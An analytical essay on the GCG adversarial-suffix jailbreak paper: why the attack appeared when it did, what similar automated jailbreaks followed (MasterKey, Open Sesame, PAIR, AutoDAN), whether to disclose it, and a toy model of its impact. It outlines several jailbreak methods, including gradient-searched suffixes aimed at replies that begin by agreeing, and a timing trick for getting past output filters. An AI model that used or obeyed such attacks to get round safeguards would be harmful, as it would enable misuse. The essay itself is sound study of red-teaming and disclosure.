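Zou and colleagues did not present their method as a major advance, since its parts already existed in similar forms. In his December 2023 talk, Kolter called the search "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradients.

Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had carried out such a simple attack before because earlier researchers were mostly trying to fool text classifiers. An attack on a classifier is meaningful only if a person would still read the altered text the same way, so there was little point in adding gibberish. Attacks on chatbots have no such restriction, but until shortly before the paper, no model had been capable enough for its forbidden answers to be worth extracting.

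The dates support this explanation. The search needs a chatbot whose weights anyone can download. Vicuna's weights came out on 30 March 2023, Guanaco's in May and Llama 2's in July. When the GCG paper appeared later that month, Vicuna had been available for just under four months, while AutoPrompt, the 2020 method that GCG extends, had been public for almost three years.

Even interested researchers could miss the attack. Carlini and colleagues attacked Vicuna in June and mostly failed, though they had the right model and plenty of expertise. They had also noticed that a model which begins with harmful output tends to continue. But they tried to make the model produce toxic words rather than a reply that began by agreeing to the request, and they used different search methods.

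The choice of target seems to have mattered a great deal, since AutoPrompt matched GCG on Vicuna once it also aimed for a reply that began by agreeing to the request. So from Vicuna's release at the end of March, anyone who thought of that target could have jailbroken the model with AutoPrompt, which was already published. By early July, Wei and colleagues had also shown that asking a chatbot to start its reply with an acceptance often worked.

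The main reason not to take this argument too far is that AutoPrompt's single shared suffix did far worse than GCG's on Llama 2. A team using AutoPrompt might well have concluded that better-trained models were fairly safe. Zou and colleagues also reported transfer to commercial chatbots only for GCG suffixes, so their results don't show whether AutoPrompt's would have worked on ChatGPT. GCG's success on ChatGPT was the result that made the news.

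Still, GCG was only a small change from AutoPrompt, and researchers could have reached a similar method in other ways. Zou and colleagues thought that a version of ARCA, one of the methods that had failed in June, might do better than GCG if it considered every position in the suffix at once.

Another team might not have needed all three elements either. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that GCG suffixes can work on other requests and models even when the search uses only one request and one model. Ben-Tov and colleagues found large differences between suffixes made this way, so a team might have needed several attempts to get a good one. But it could have discovered by accident that its suffixes transferred.

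### How long might the delay have been?

One kind of automatic jailbreak was already public when the suffix paper appeared. In *MasterKey*, first posted earlier that July, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on known jailbreak prompts so that it would write new ones. In an October revision, they report that these prompts succeeded 21.58% of the time on average across commercial chatbots, compared with 7.33% for existing prompts. The rates were 14.51% on Bard and 13.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

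This makes it hard to accept Gray Swan's claim that GCG was the first automated jailbreaking method. More plausibly, it was the first gradient search that reliably broke chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Automated jailbreaks in general would have arrived just as soon without the suffix paper.

More automatic attacks appeared that autumn, but their authors had all read the suffix paper:

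- In September, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, found suffixes without using a model's weights. Their program started with random strings, kept the ones that brought the model's replies closest to a target answer, and combined and altered them over 100 generations. Like the 2023 paper, they use "universal" for a suffix that works on many requests. They took their requests from that paper's test set.
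- On 12 October, eleven weeks after the suffix paper, Chao and colleagues released PAIR, in which one chatbot writes jailbreaks for another. They cite GCG and compare their results with it, but they took their inspiration from the way people manipulate one another.
- Later in October, Zhu and colleagues released AutoDAN, the attack with readable suffixes. They took its objective directly from the suffix paper.

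Of the three, PAIR is the most likely to have appeared at about the same time anyway, since it uses neither gradients nor suffixes. The other two show that capable teams could finish such a project within three months of learning that it was possible, but they are weak evidence of how long those teams would have taken to try it unprompted.

The lack of a clearly independent version of GCG after July is also weak evidence, because researchers no longer had a reason to publish one. Carlini described a similar effect in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He said he had broken so many image defences partly because he does it "before other people get to it", so other people do it less.

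The team behind Carlini's June paper might have been the most likely to find the method next. Its introduction called on researchers to explore whether better text attacks could break chatbots with refusal training. But two of the team, Carlini and Nasr, commented on drafts of the July paper and later became co-authors, and Carlini (2023) calls GCG "our attack" in his slides. Their later work therefore cannot show what they would have done on their own.

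If somebody was equally likely to discover the attack in any month once Vicuna was available, the first discovery after four months suggests that, without this paper, the next would have come about four months later. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single discovery, and an average wait of two months or two years would not be surprising either.

Carlini said in his interview that he had published a clever way to attack image classifiers, and that another group replaced it with a simpler one six months to a year later. Given this example and the small number of missing steps, a reasonable guess is that GCG or something close to it would have appeared a few months to a year later without this paper.

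### Would people have heard about it anyway?

Newspapers had already covered jailbreaks by July 2023, so readers could have learned that chatbots' safeguards fail. The new findings in the suffix paper were that a program could produce jailbreaks and that nobody knew how to stop it. These findings reached the national press only because Wang decided to try a suffix on ChatGPT and the Times featured the result prominently. Another team might have done equally good research without having the same luck.

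A later discovery might also have looked less impressive, since GCG suffixes rarely worked on the January 2024 version of GPT-4 that Chao and colleagues tested. But OpenAI may have made GPT-4 more resistant partly because of the suffix paper, and without the paper that version might have been easier to jailbreak. The same suffixes still worked on more than half of the requests to GPT-3.5, so a reporter in early 2024 could have written that gibberish jailbroke an OpenAI model.

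The companies' response depended less on this paper. They already had strong reasons to work on safeguards, including fear that their models would be misused for weapons and their plans to sell agents. Evidence from Deng and colleagues also suggests that some defences existed before the paper came out. They measured how long Bard and Bing Chat took to reply and inferred that both services checked their answers for forbidden material while writing them. Neither company had disclosed this, and timing is indirect evidence, but the researchers used the inference to design prompts that got past the checks.

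Without the paper, OpenAI would have had no published suffix to block and Google would not have tried GCG on Gemini, but these differences are small.

It is harder to tell whether Gray Swan would exist without the paper. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 interview, Fredrikson says the company helps frontier labs test their safeguards and grew out of research he and Kolter had been doing at Carnegie Mellon for over a decade. They might have founded it anyway. But the suffix paper showed that their research applied to products the labs were selling, which probably made it easier to find customers.

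### The decision to publish everything

Zou and colleagues released the method, the code and several working suffixes. They argued, in the paper and on their website, that the techniques were easy to implement and had appeared in similar forms before, and that any dedicated team trying to get harmful content out of language models would eventually have found them. In their view, the paper added little harm for the time being because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread, and people needed to know about the weakness early because the danger would grow as companies gave chatbots the ability to act.

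In December, Kolter still thought that releasing the code and data had been "the right strategy". He wanted people to know about the weakness when they decided where to use language models. Carlini's more general reason for publishing easy attacks is that the people who know an attack is easy "are not going to write the papers".

Publishing the code also let other researchers use GCG to test their defences. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026) describes a recent test that used public attacks. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, combined published jailbreaks with a few of its own to make about 1,500 attacks, and tried them on four leading models. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers and regulators can learn a lot from this comparison, but anyone who wants to misuse Grok or Gemini can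 collect the same published jailbreaks.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers should be more cautious and report jailbreaks to companies privately, as security researchers do with software flaws, because a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. It also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. These reports are a reason to take the harm more seriously than people did in 2023, when the usual example was a chatbot explaining how to hot-wire a car, but they are not evidence that anyone in the group has used an adversarial suffix.

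According to *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2 and released them in stages. A delay makes sense if the developer can use the time to write a fix. In 2023 the companies could block particular suffixes within days, but nobody knew how to block all of them, so it is unclear what a longer delay would have achieved. The lack of a fix is also an argument against publishing, since attackers could use the code immediately and defenders could do little with it.

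Zou and colleagues could have released only part of their work at first. Deng and colleagues reported their jailbreaks to the companies, published a few examples and held back the full set until the companies had dealt with the problem. Zou and colleagues could have published the paper and held back the code for some months. That would have stopped people who could run a program but not write one. It would hardly have slowed a skilled attacker, because the paper describes the short algorithm in full. It would also have slowed the researchers who were testing defences.

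On balance, publishing the method was reasonable in 2023, because chatbots could do little harm and other researchers were close behind. Releasing working suffixes was harder to justify, because they let anyone try the attack without a graphics processor, and researchers with the code could have made their own.

### If others would soon have found it, how much credit is due?

The argument that others would soon have found the attack is a good defence against the charge of recklessness, but it also reduces the credit the paper deserves for the discovery. If another team would have published the same attack in November 2023, the paper added only four months of misuse and four months of warning for defenders.

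A simple model shows how this works:

impact = (value per month of earlier knowledge × months gained) − harm done sooner

If the extra harm also builds up month by month, the harm done sooner is the monthly harm multiplied by the same number of months. The two examples below use invented numbers in arbitrary units and differ only in how much defenders use the warning.

| | Defenders use the warning | Defenders mostly ignore it |
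|---|---|---|
| Value per month | 10 | 1 |
| Harm per month | 2 | 2 |
| Months gained | 6 | 6 |
| Total value | 60 | 6 |
| Harm done sooner | 12 | 12 |
| Impact | +48 | −6 |

Doubling the months gained changes the results to +96 and −12, and halving them gives +24 and −3. The number of months affects the size of the paper's effect but not whether it was good or harmful, which depends only on whether the value per month is greater than the harm per month.

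That changes if attackers and defenders would have found the method at different times. Zou and colleagues had in mind a team that wanted harmful content, and such a team might have kept the method secret. Suppose attackers would have found it after two months and defenders after twelve. The paper's impact would then be positive even if defenders mostly ignored the warning, with a value of 1 × 12 minus a harm of 2 × 2, or +8. If the times were reversed, the impact would be negative even in the good case, since 10 × 2 is less than 2 × 12.

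The researchers known to have been close to the discovery worked at universities and at Google DeepMind, and they publish their work. Attackers who were close would have had good reason to stay quiet, so the lack of evidence for them is only weak evidence that there were none. If researchers who publish would have made the discovery first, their paper would have informed attackers and defenders at the same time, and the simple version of the model applies.

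The real harm per month was probably low. No known crime depended on a suffix, though one would be hard to detect, and hand-written jailbreaks were easier to use. The value per month is harder to estimate. The companies did little with the warning in the first few months. Other researchers started testing defences within weeks, but later attacks broke many of them. If the harm was close to zero, even a modest value would make the paper's impact positive.

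### Credit for timing and presentation

In this model, the next team's paper is a perfect replacement, but it might not have been. Rando, who thinks most jailbreak papers are not worth writing, asks researchers to consider whether a project will uncover a previously unknown vulnerability, and the suffix paper did uncover one. The June test had left open whether refusal training protected Vicuna. Zou and colleagues settled that question and deserve credit for it, even though the pieces of their method were old.

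Zou and colleagues also presented the result unusually clearly. They described a short algorithm, released working code, and showed the effect on a product that millions of people used. A less complete paper might have broken only Vicuna, or used a search too complicated for others to repeat. Willison could check the result on ChatGPT the same day, and he was still referring to the paper by its title in June 2026.

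Presenting a weakness clearly can save more time than finding it early. If the next paper to report this one had been obscure, other researchers might have taken another year to notice the problem, and that year would count toward the time this paper saved. But this credit is for explaining and demonstrating the weakness, and it is much easier to defend than a claim that nobody else would have found it.
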